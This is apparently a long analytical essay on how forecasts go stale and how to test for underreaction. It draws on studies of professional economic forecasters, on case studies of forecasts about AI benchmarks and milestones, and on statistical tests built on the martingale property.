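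When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both Metaculus and PredictionBook. This comparison is the relevant one for staleness because the gap between an early and a late score on one question estimates how much accuracy is lost by leaving the early forecast unchanged. The size of the effect is not usable, however, because the average slopes, 0.0030 a day on Metaculus and 0.0025 on PredictionBook, would push the Brier score above its maximum of 1 in about a year. The PredictionBook slope also made sense only after niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts.

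Someone running a dashboard could get a better estimate from the dashboard's own records. For resolved questions, she can score the forecast displayed on a given day and the refreshed forecast from a month later, then average the difference between the scores. For questions that are still open, as many AI questions will be for years, she can use the squared gap between the old and refreshed forecasts. This overstates the loss of accuracy if the refreshed forecasts are noisy. Random errors of about 10 percentage points in the reviewers' judgement would add 0.01 to the average squared gap even if there had been no news.

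### How often professional forecasters revise

Economists have studied unrevised forecasts for more than twenty years, mostly to understand inflation. In *Sticky Information versus Sticky Prices*, Mankiw and Reis (2002) proposed a model in which a fixed fraction of firms gets up-to-date information each quarter and the rest keep setting prices by their old plans. They set the fraction at 25% and gave every firm the same chance of updating, however long ago it last did so. A firm therefore updates once a year on average, and at any time about a third of firms (0.75⁴ = 0.32) have gone a full year without updating. In this model, a change in monetary policy has its greatest effect on inflation after seven quarters. The 25% was an assumption about firms, though, and professional forecasters may update more often because forecasting is their job.

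*Inattentive professional forecasters* (Le Bihan and Andrade, 2013) measured how often professional forecasters revise their forecasts. It used the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which experts at financial and research institutions forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area, and checked whether each expert's forecast for a given calendar year had changed since the previous quarter. *Conditional Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts* (Glas and Heinisch, 2022) repeated the measurement with 89 forecasters and more recent data.

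| Share of forecasts changed since the previous quarter | 1999–2012 (Le Bihan and Andrade) | 2002–2019 (Glas and Heinisch) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 72% | 77% |
| Growth | 80% | 80% |
| Unemployment | 75% | 74% |

About a quarter of these forecasts stayed the same for three months, while governments published new figures on all three subjects. Some of the experts had probably reviewed their forecasts and decided that nothing needed changing. In a special survey by the bank in 2019, most said that they fully updated their forecasts every quarter.

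The experts' interest-rate and oil-price forecasts show how misleading an unchanged forecast can be. They changed their interest-rate forecasts only 55% of the time, which Glas and Heinisch attribute to the bank rarely changing its rate in those years. Excluding 2015 to 2019, they changed them 72% of the time. They changed their oil-price forecasts 95% of the time, which Glas and Heinisch take as evidence that limited capacity to process information does not explain the unchanged forecasts elsewhere. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers built the current-year oil figures partly from actual prices, which change every quarter whatever the forecaster does. For the following year, the researchers used the experts' own numbers, and the experts changed 80 to 84% of oil-price forecasts and 68 to 75% of inflation forecasts.

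Unrevised forecasts also explain only part of the experts' errors. Le Bihan and Andrade found that experts disagreed even when they had all just revised. To account for this, the two researchers combined sticky information with a second model, noisy information, in which people follow the news constantly but see it imperfectly and so move only part of the way. In the earlier example, Ben, who hasn't looked since January, is like someone in the sticky information model, and Carla, who looked but moved too little, is like someone in the noisy one. Cordeiro, Gaglianone and Issler (2015) report in *Inattention in Individual Expectations* that even the combined model could not reproduce such large and persistent errors alongside so little disagreement. When they fitted the same kind of model to Brazilian inflation forecasts, it matched the data only by assuming much more inattention than they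 observed.

A quarterly survey can't show whether someone revised more than once in a quarter, so monthly data measure the frequency of revisions more accurately. Sheng and Wallen, in *Information Rigidity in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used monthly forecasts of growth and inflation in seven large economies from 1990 to 2012 and found no revision in about half of the months. When they kept only two surveys a year from the same data, the apparent time between revisions grew by about five months. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, followed about 100 forecasters a year on Bloomberg, a financial data service, from 2010 to 2019. These forecasters changed their US inflation forecast in 43% of months. At that rate, 81% would change it at least once a quarter, which is close to the European figure for inflation.

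The Bloomberg data also allow a rough estimate of how much error a forecaster adds by not revising. The algebra for the Brier score also applies to the squared error of a numerical forecast. When these forecasters revised, they moved by 0.25 percentage points on average, so someone who skipped a typical revision would add about 0.06 (0.25 squared) to her expected squared error. That is an increase of nearly a quarter over the average squared error of 0.26. The true increase is probably somewhat smaller, because Baley and Turen also found that revisions tended to be larger than the news justified.

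Revisions became rarer towards the end of the year, even though forecasters had more information about the final figure. Baley and Turen attribute this partly to the drawbacks of revising and partly to a wish to stay close to the consensus, which everyone on Bloomberg can see. *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, points out that a forecaster may have to justify a change to supervisors or clients, and that frequent changes can look indecisive. A published forecast can therefore be out of date even when the forecaster's private opinion is current, and a reminder to look at the news would not fix that.

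Sheng and Wallen found that professional forecasters revised more often in recessions and when markets were volatile. Cornand and Hubert, in *What lessons can we learn from the heterogeneity in inflation expectations*, found the same for volatile inflation, and treat it as evidence against the simple sticky-information model, in which the chance of updating never changes. This should keep the harm from outdated forecasts below what a fixed rate of updating would imply, since forecasters are more likely to revise in the months when an old forecast does the most harm. But volunteers who forecast AI capabilities may not follow this pattern because, unlike professionals, they have no employer expecting a forecast and no data arriving on a published schedule. The tournament volunteers, who were in a similar position, mostly made one or two forecasts on a question and stopped.

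## How AI forecasts fared when new models arrived

Forecasters have badly underestimated upcoming AI models several times since 2021. In most of the cases below, the forecast was wrong from the start, and the failure to update it only left the error uncorrected. The forecast in the last row was much too high.

| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Refreshed before the outcome? | Likely fault |
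|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest forecasters, August 2021 | Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Not known | Unclear |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | No | Probably wrong when made, later also stale |
| Biology experts and generalist forecasters, December 2024 to February 2025 | When AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | No | Wrong when made |
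| AI experts, August to September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | Happened in November 2026 | Not known | Unclear |
| AI experts, November to December 2025 | Best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | No | Wrong when made, by less than it seems |
| AI experts, April to May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | No, the result came during the survey | Probably underreaction, then stale |
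| Superforecasters and biology experts, 2025 | Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | No | Wrong when made |

### Forecasts that closed before the news came

MATH is a set of competition problems for school students. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, expected the best model to score 12.7% on it by the end of June 2022. The best score by then was 50.3%. We can't tell from these two figures whether the forecasters misjudged the trend in 2021 or stopped following it afterwards.

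There is a fuller record for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. (Philip Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist.) The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. On AI, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

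| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Nobody could change these forecasts after October 2022, so by 2025 they were almost certainly out of date. They were probably also too low from the start. By the martingale property, a sound forecast that starts at s has at most an s/x chance of ever reaching a higher level x. A sound forecast of 2.3% therefore has at most a 4.6% chance of ever rising to 50%.

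All three benchmark scores were higher than the superforecasters had thought likely. If their probabilities were sound and the outcomes independent, the chance of all three happening would be about 1 in 740. The outcomes weren't independent, because faster AI progress would raise every score. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all three could not exceed 7.2%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave to any one of them.

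Forecasters may also have underreacted somewhat to the MATH result. The score of 50.3% was public for the last four months of the tournament, when they could all still revise their forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend. A computer can update the trend forecast on the day a new result comes out, and a dashboard could show it next to the human forecast.

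### The virology test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, most with an image, about practical laboratory problems. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their expertise, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

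The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most said after 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, o3 had matched the best team.

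As far as the published results show, AI reached this level shortly after the survey. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already passed an easier test by beating the median individual virologist, but SecureBio discovered this only about a year later.

The forecasters could not have looked up how AI compared with a team of virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's report, explains that the researchers ran that comparison after seeing how strongly the risk forecasts depended on it. The forecast was already wrong when it was made, so a reminder to review it in March would have done nothing. Testing the existing models before the survey would have helped much more.

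In the same survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI met that condition within months. But when the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for another study in the second half of 2025, their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. These were mostly or entirely different people, and they may have doubted that a written test is much of a guide to laboratory work. Still, an organisation that collects conditional forecasts shouldn't assume that anyone will adopt the revised number when the condition is met.

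### An expert panel surveyed in waves

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Because each wave mostly covers a new subject, the panel is better at producing new forecasts than at updating old ones. The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on new models.

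In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, within a few weeks of the survey closing.

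The forecast missed by less than it seems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the question was asked, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. A lucky high score is more likely when several models are tested and the question counts the best result. The result therefore doesn't show that AI made five years' progress in a month, but the forecast was still too low, because forecasters should have allowed for this luck as well as for progress.

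The eighth wave of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

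The experts' forecast almost exactly matches the old trend. An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, and to 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months. There was public evidence for the faster rate by April, so the experts seem to have underreacted, although they may not have worked from a trend.

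After 8 May the forecast was also out of date. It implied growth from 3.1 to 3.4 hours over the rest of the year, a doubling time of nearly five years, which hardly anyone would have defended. Yet the survey closed on 11 May, and its published medians did not change.

METR's November figure was about a working week, measured on its changed set of tasks. If the ratio between the two horizons has held, that suggests an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours. The median expert in the eighth wave expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

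#### Famous mathematical problems

In its second wave, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part between 18 August and 15 September 2025, just after AI had reached gold level at the olympiad. Experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, as Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, 14 months after the survey.

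If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the period to the end of 2030, they would have given about a 5% chance by November 2026. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this one case can't show that the forecast was wrong when they made it. By the autumn of 2026, when AI was proving other well-known conjectures, a forecaster who reconsidered the question would surely have given more than 20%. A single survey can't show how quickly the experts changed their estimates, and anyone who quoted the 20% that autumn was using a forecast made before most of the evidence appeared.

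#### A question asked twice

LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from wave one. Panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise.

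The averages obscure revisions in both directions. Among participants, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The outcome will not be known until 2040, so nobody can yet say whose revisions were accurate.

The standard for scoring a forecast can also go out of date. ForecastBench is an ongoing comparison of forecasts by AI models and people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. LEAP's fifth wave had included a question about when AI would overtake superforecasters on this benchmark. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters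 Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the answers left out important detail from the full report. It is hard to settle who was right without a current human score.

### Forecasters who publish their revisions

In April 2025, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. Its authors have since revised their forecasts publicly and explained why, which makes their mistakes easier to classify.

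The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had last published forecasts three months earlier.

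The forecasts changed partly because the old ones were out of date. METR had since updated its method, and there were new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They did so partly after looking more closely at data they already had, so some of the error was in the original forecasts.

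Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change brings the milestone forward by a little over six months. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from a new view of the target rather than of how fast AI was moving. A dashboard that recorded only the two forecast dates would not have shown this.

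*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of a planned series of quarterly revisions, was due in the second quarter but came out in August because other publications took priority. It reports only slightly shorter timelines, so the delay did little harm. The method changed more than the result. The authors now rely mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and they state that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Previously some of them had made this assumption and others hadn't thought much about it. Someone who compared the April and August numbers without reading the text could mistake the effect of clarifying this assumption for a change of opinion.

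The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. By August the estimate had risen to 70 to 90%, but the project had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase.

Other forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the same author, reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 then did much better than he expected, and that Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Two consecutive surprises in the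 same direction may be a sign of underreaction, but distinguishing that from bad luck takes a longer series and a formal test.

Large surveys are updated much less often. In early 2026, the most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues could cite was from 2023. They give its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task as 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The size of that change is hard to interpret, because differences in wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

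### Forecasts that were close or too high

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
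| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a much better record than the tournament's, for two likely reasons. The forecasts looked only a year ahead, and the participants came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, where many readers expect fast progress. Half of the participants thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those who expected such machines soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

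The survey also shows how outdated figures can make a forecast less accurate. OpenAI announced o3's results around the time the survey opened, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey's release, by which time some participants had already reasoned from the old ones. Even so, the median SWE-bench forecast was too high.

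The old starting point affected the revenue forecast more. Participants expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Had they applied the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, cutting the error by about 40%. Epoch AI's own estimate of the effect is smaller, because many of the participants who explained their answers expected revenue to grow only two- to threefold a year.

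Cotra, who came third, had entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did.

In biology, AI models have scored higher on tests than people expected but have helped novices less than expected in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use AI models as well as the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters predicted, at the median, that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures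 were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest for the AI group, at 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

These forecasts were too recent for their age to explain the error. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents saw the result and one another's forecasts, and answered again. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%. This moved them almost all the way to the first trial's result, which may be too large a revision, because that result depends on about four successes among 77 trial participants and the new trial would use better models. On the risk of a major outbreak, by contrast, 30 of the 65 kept their forecasts unchanged, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

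Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. An early analysis of 259 AI questions on Metaculus used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. For 41 questions about whether a development would happen by some date, the probabilities added up to about 17 developments, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts were sound and the questions independent, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But one slow year for AI affects many questions at once, so this is weak evidence of a bias towards expecting progress. Some of the developments failed to happen only because nobody had tried, or because the researchers hadn't submitted their result to a journal as the question required.

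On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast on half and slower on the other half. Only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the community's range, where about eight should have been, so these forecasters were more overconfident than biased toward fast or slow progress.

### What the choice of cases does to the record

Writers on AI risk naturally cite the forecasts that underestimated AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the factors that worsen every risk, because capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Records that include every forecast are more mixed. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so they can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

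Full records also help to rule out the explanation that forecasters were too cautious about technology in general. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A dashboard operator who adjusted all their forecasts towards faster progress would therefore have made some of them worse.

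Questions about when something will happen introduce a less obvious bias, because a forecast of 2030 can prove too late in any year before then but can't prove too early until 2030 has passed. Suppose forecasters give ten milestones a median date of 2030, and their forecasts are sound. By the end of 2026, perhaps two of the ten have happened, both early. Anyone who looks only at resolved questions will conclude that forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress.

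This problem affected the Metaculus analysis. Seven of its 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. The analyst then checked the unresolved questions too. Across all 41 questions, the community had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two of those five had happened.

This objection applies to the forecasts about the virology test, the olympiad medal, the Millennium problem and the coding score that experts expected in 2030. It doesn't apply to forecasts of scores on a fixed date, because a score below the forecast would have counted as an error just as a score above it did. On those questions, forecasters still underestimated scores on MATH (twice), MMLU, QuALITY and Cybench. They were close on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

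## Testing whether forecasters react too little

In the earlier example, Carla underreacted because she stopped at 40% when the evidence supported 80%. An auditor of real forecasts can't look up what the evidence supported, but can check for patterns that shouldn't appear, on average, in the forecasts of someone who uses all her information. Economists have three tests of this kind, all based on the martingale property. The most recent is in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021).

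### Correlation between successive revisions

Suppose Carla goes on closing a third of the gap between her forecast and 80% every week. After her first revision of 20 points, the next two are 13.3 and 8.9 points, each two thirds of the one before. Anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the second. The correlation test fits a line to many such pairs:

revision now = a + b × previous revision

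If forecasters use all their information, b is zero. A positive b suggests underreaction. For Carla, b would be 0.67, the share of the gap she leaves open each time. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50.

The test needs many questions, each with at least three forecasts made at regular intervals. It doesn't need outcomes, so an auditor can run it now on questions about 2030. If each question has only a few forecasts, pooling the questions gives the test more power, as Clements (1997) showed in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*.

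Random noise in the forecasts hides underreaction. If a forecaster enters 42% when she means 40%, her next entry will probably correct the error, so a rise tends to precede a fall. Suppose genuine revisions have a standard deviation of 2 points and each entry has a random error of 1 point. Successive revisions then have a correlation of −0.17, even though nobody has overreacted.

Standard significance tests are also unreliable here, because forecasts near 0% or 100% move much less than forecasts near 50%. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated samples of 100 forecast histories by perfectly rational forecasters, an ordinary correlation test wrongly detected a fault in 67% of the samples. An auditor should use a version of the test that allows for unequal variances, labeled "heteroskedasticity-robust" in statistical software.

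### Regression of errors on revisions

The error test asks whether forecasts are still too low after people raise them:

outcome − forecast = a + b × latest revision

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If b is positive, events happen more often than forecast after upward revisions and less often after downward ones, so the revisions were too small.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, designed this test for average forecasts. For example, the 20 forecasters from the first section all started at 30%, and each would move to 80% after seeing a test result. When half of them have revised, the average is 55%, up 25 points. If 80% is the right probability, the average error over many such questions is also 25 points, so b is 1. In general, if a share λ of forecasters haven't yet taken in the news, b = λ/(1 −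 λ), so the auditor can calculate λ from b.

For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that forecasters updated only every six or seven months on average. The European surveys suggest faster updating, with experts changing about three quarters of their inflation forecasts every quarter. Differences between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the average forecast can also adjust slowly because people revise on time and move only part of the way. The value of b is the same whether forecasters revise too rarely or too little.

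The average forecast can react too little even when individual forecasters don't. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreacted while the consensus underreacted. This can happen if each forecaster overreacts to her own information but lacks everyone else's. Fuhrer, however, found that individuals underreact significantly in both American and European surveys. An auditor should therefore test individual forecasts as well as the aggregate.

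For AI questions, the main drawback is that the test needs outcomes, and one fast or slow year affects many of them at once. If 40 questions about benchmark scores resolve in a year when progress speeds up, forecasters who gave the speed-up a reasonable 20% chance will seem to have underreacted. Together, the 40 questions provide little more evidence than one observation. Results from one period also may not hold in the next. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* found that the systematic errors in US inflation forecasts have not stayed the same since 1970.

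### Movement and uncertainty

The movement test compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is the forecast times its complement:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a sound forecaster, the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty. From the time a question opens until it resolves, the expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

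Suppose two forecasters start at 20% and finish at 100%. The starting uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One moves in four steps of 20 points, so her movement is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, the expected amount. The other moves in eight steps of 10 points, so his movement is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, half the expected amount. A ratio of one half, averaged over many questions, would be clear evidence of underreaction.

On a single question, a run of updates in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster reacts too little. Suppose a company will release a model only if it passes eight reviews, and a sound forecaster starts with a 20% chance of release. Each pass raises her forecast by 10 points, and any failure sends it to zero. For her forecasts to be sound, the chance of passing must be 2/3 at the first review, 3/4 at the second, and so on up to 9/10 at the last. These chances multiply to 20%, which matches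 her starting forecast. Every time the release goes ahead, she will have raised her forecast by 10 points eight times in a row.

Of 100 such questions, about 20 end in a release, with movement of 0.08 each. In the other 80, the forecast drops to zero at some point, and the average movement is 0.18. The overall average is 0.16, as it should be. An auditor who studied only the questions that ended in a release would wrongly conclude that the forecaster moved half as much as she should have.

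Augenblick and Rabin proved that a single record is never enough to establish that a forecast moved too little, however small the movement. Their main test subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the squared change in the forecast at each revision, then checks whether the average over many questions differs from zero. Their rule of thumb requires total movement of at least 3, which takes about 19 resolved questions that started at 20%, or 64 that started at 5%.

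Detecting mild underreaction takes much more data. The table shows how often two of the tests detected underreaction in simulated forecasters who gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight.

| Independent questions | Movement test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 8% |
| 30 | 25% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 14% |

Since both tests raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, the correlation test is close to useless here. The movement test is much better, but even with 100 questions it misses more than a third of the cases where forecasters react too little.

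Noise adds movement, so it hides underreaction in this test too. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters in the geopolitical tournament, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Noise alone would explain this only if forecasts near 50% had random errors with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which seems too large. The excess was also a stable trait among the more active forecasters, with a correlation of 0.71 between its size in the first and second halves of a year.

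None of the three tests detects a stale individual forecast. Ben, who entered 40% in January and hasn't looked since, has made no revisions to correlate. If he later reads the news and moves to 80%, his record looks like that of someone who received the news late. The tests can detect many stale forecasts in an average, because the forecasters' separate jumps make the average move gradually. If the individual forecasts pass but the average fails, either some forecasts are stale or the forecasters know different things. The auditor can check whether staleness is the cause by averaging only the recently refreshed forecasts.

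Forecasts that start much too low can even register as overreaction. If someone gives 2% to an event that should get 30% and the event happens, their forecast's movement will be huge compared with its starting uncertainty of 0.02.

### Why sound forecasts can drift

As the earlier examples with deadlines showed, a sound forecast can fall a little every day while the event could happen but hasn't. This steady fall can be mistaken for slow updating.

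Forecasts can drift even without a deadline. Suppose a forecaster at 80% expects a report that has a 90% chance of raising her forecast to 85% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 35%. The average of her possible new forecasts is 80%, so her current forecast is sound, but it will rise nine times in ten. This skew is normal when a forecast is far from 50%, because if she is right to think an event likely, most of the news should support her.

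The shape of a chart, or a run of revisions in the same direction, is not enough to show that a forecaster updates too slowly. Steady drift is at most weak evidence of slow updating, because prompt forecasters also produce it, though less often than slow ones.

The objection doesn't invalidate the three tests, because they use the average size of changes as well as their direction, so a few large rises can balance many small falls. But the data must include enough of the rare large changes. Thirty independent questions that each start at 5% have a 21% chance of all ending in "no". The auditor would then have only records of steady decline, and the correlation test could wrongly classify sound forecasts as slow.

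The movement test is the safest of the three in this situation. The starting uncertainty of those 30 questions adds up to only 1.4, so under the rule of thumb the auditor should not run it. With 64 questions, the chance that none of the events happens falls to 4%. The auditor should run the error test only after every question in the set has resolved, because events that happen early would otherwise be overrepresented.

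### What the tests show on Metaculus

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a Metaculus forecast that had fallen almost every day, and wondered whether old forecasts were holding the average up. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern in the median community forecast on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Changes on successive days were mostly negatively correlated, so a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. This was probably due to noise, because the effect was strongest on questions with few forecasts.

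On the busiest questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at roughly 0.1, and disappeared after two days. A 10-point rise would be followed, on average, by a rise of about one more point the next day, which is negligible for most purposes. But the analysis covers mostly ordinary days, so it could easily miss a delay of several weeks in forecasters' reactions to a handful of AI releases.

Another analysis, from March 2023, calculated movement and uncertainty for the community forecast over the second half of each question's life.

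| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,335 | 199 |
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 1.52 |

Both ratios are above 1, so they show no sign of underreaction. The analyst found no significant departure from sound updating, but tested each question separately and averaged the results, which wastes most of the data. Noise or low starting forecasts could account for the extra movement on AI questions. The analysis also mixed yes-or-no questions with numerical ones, and it ended before nearly all the AI results in the previous section.

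Forecasters can pass a test of updating and still be inaccurate. On the 33 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the community's average Brier score was 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that Metaculus forecasts are slow to update. They may still be slow after major AI releases, but nobody seems to have tested those days separately.

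### When people underreact in experiments

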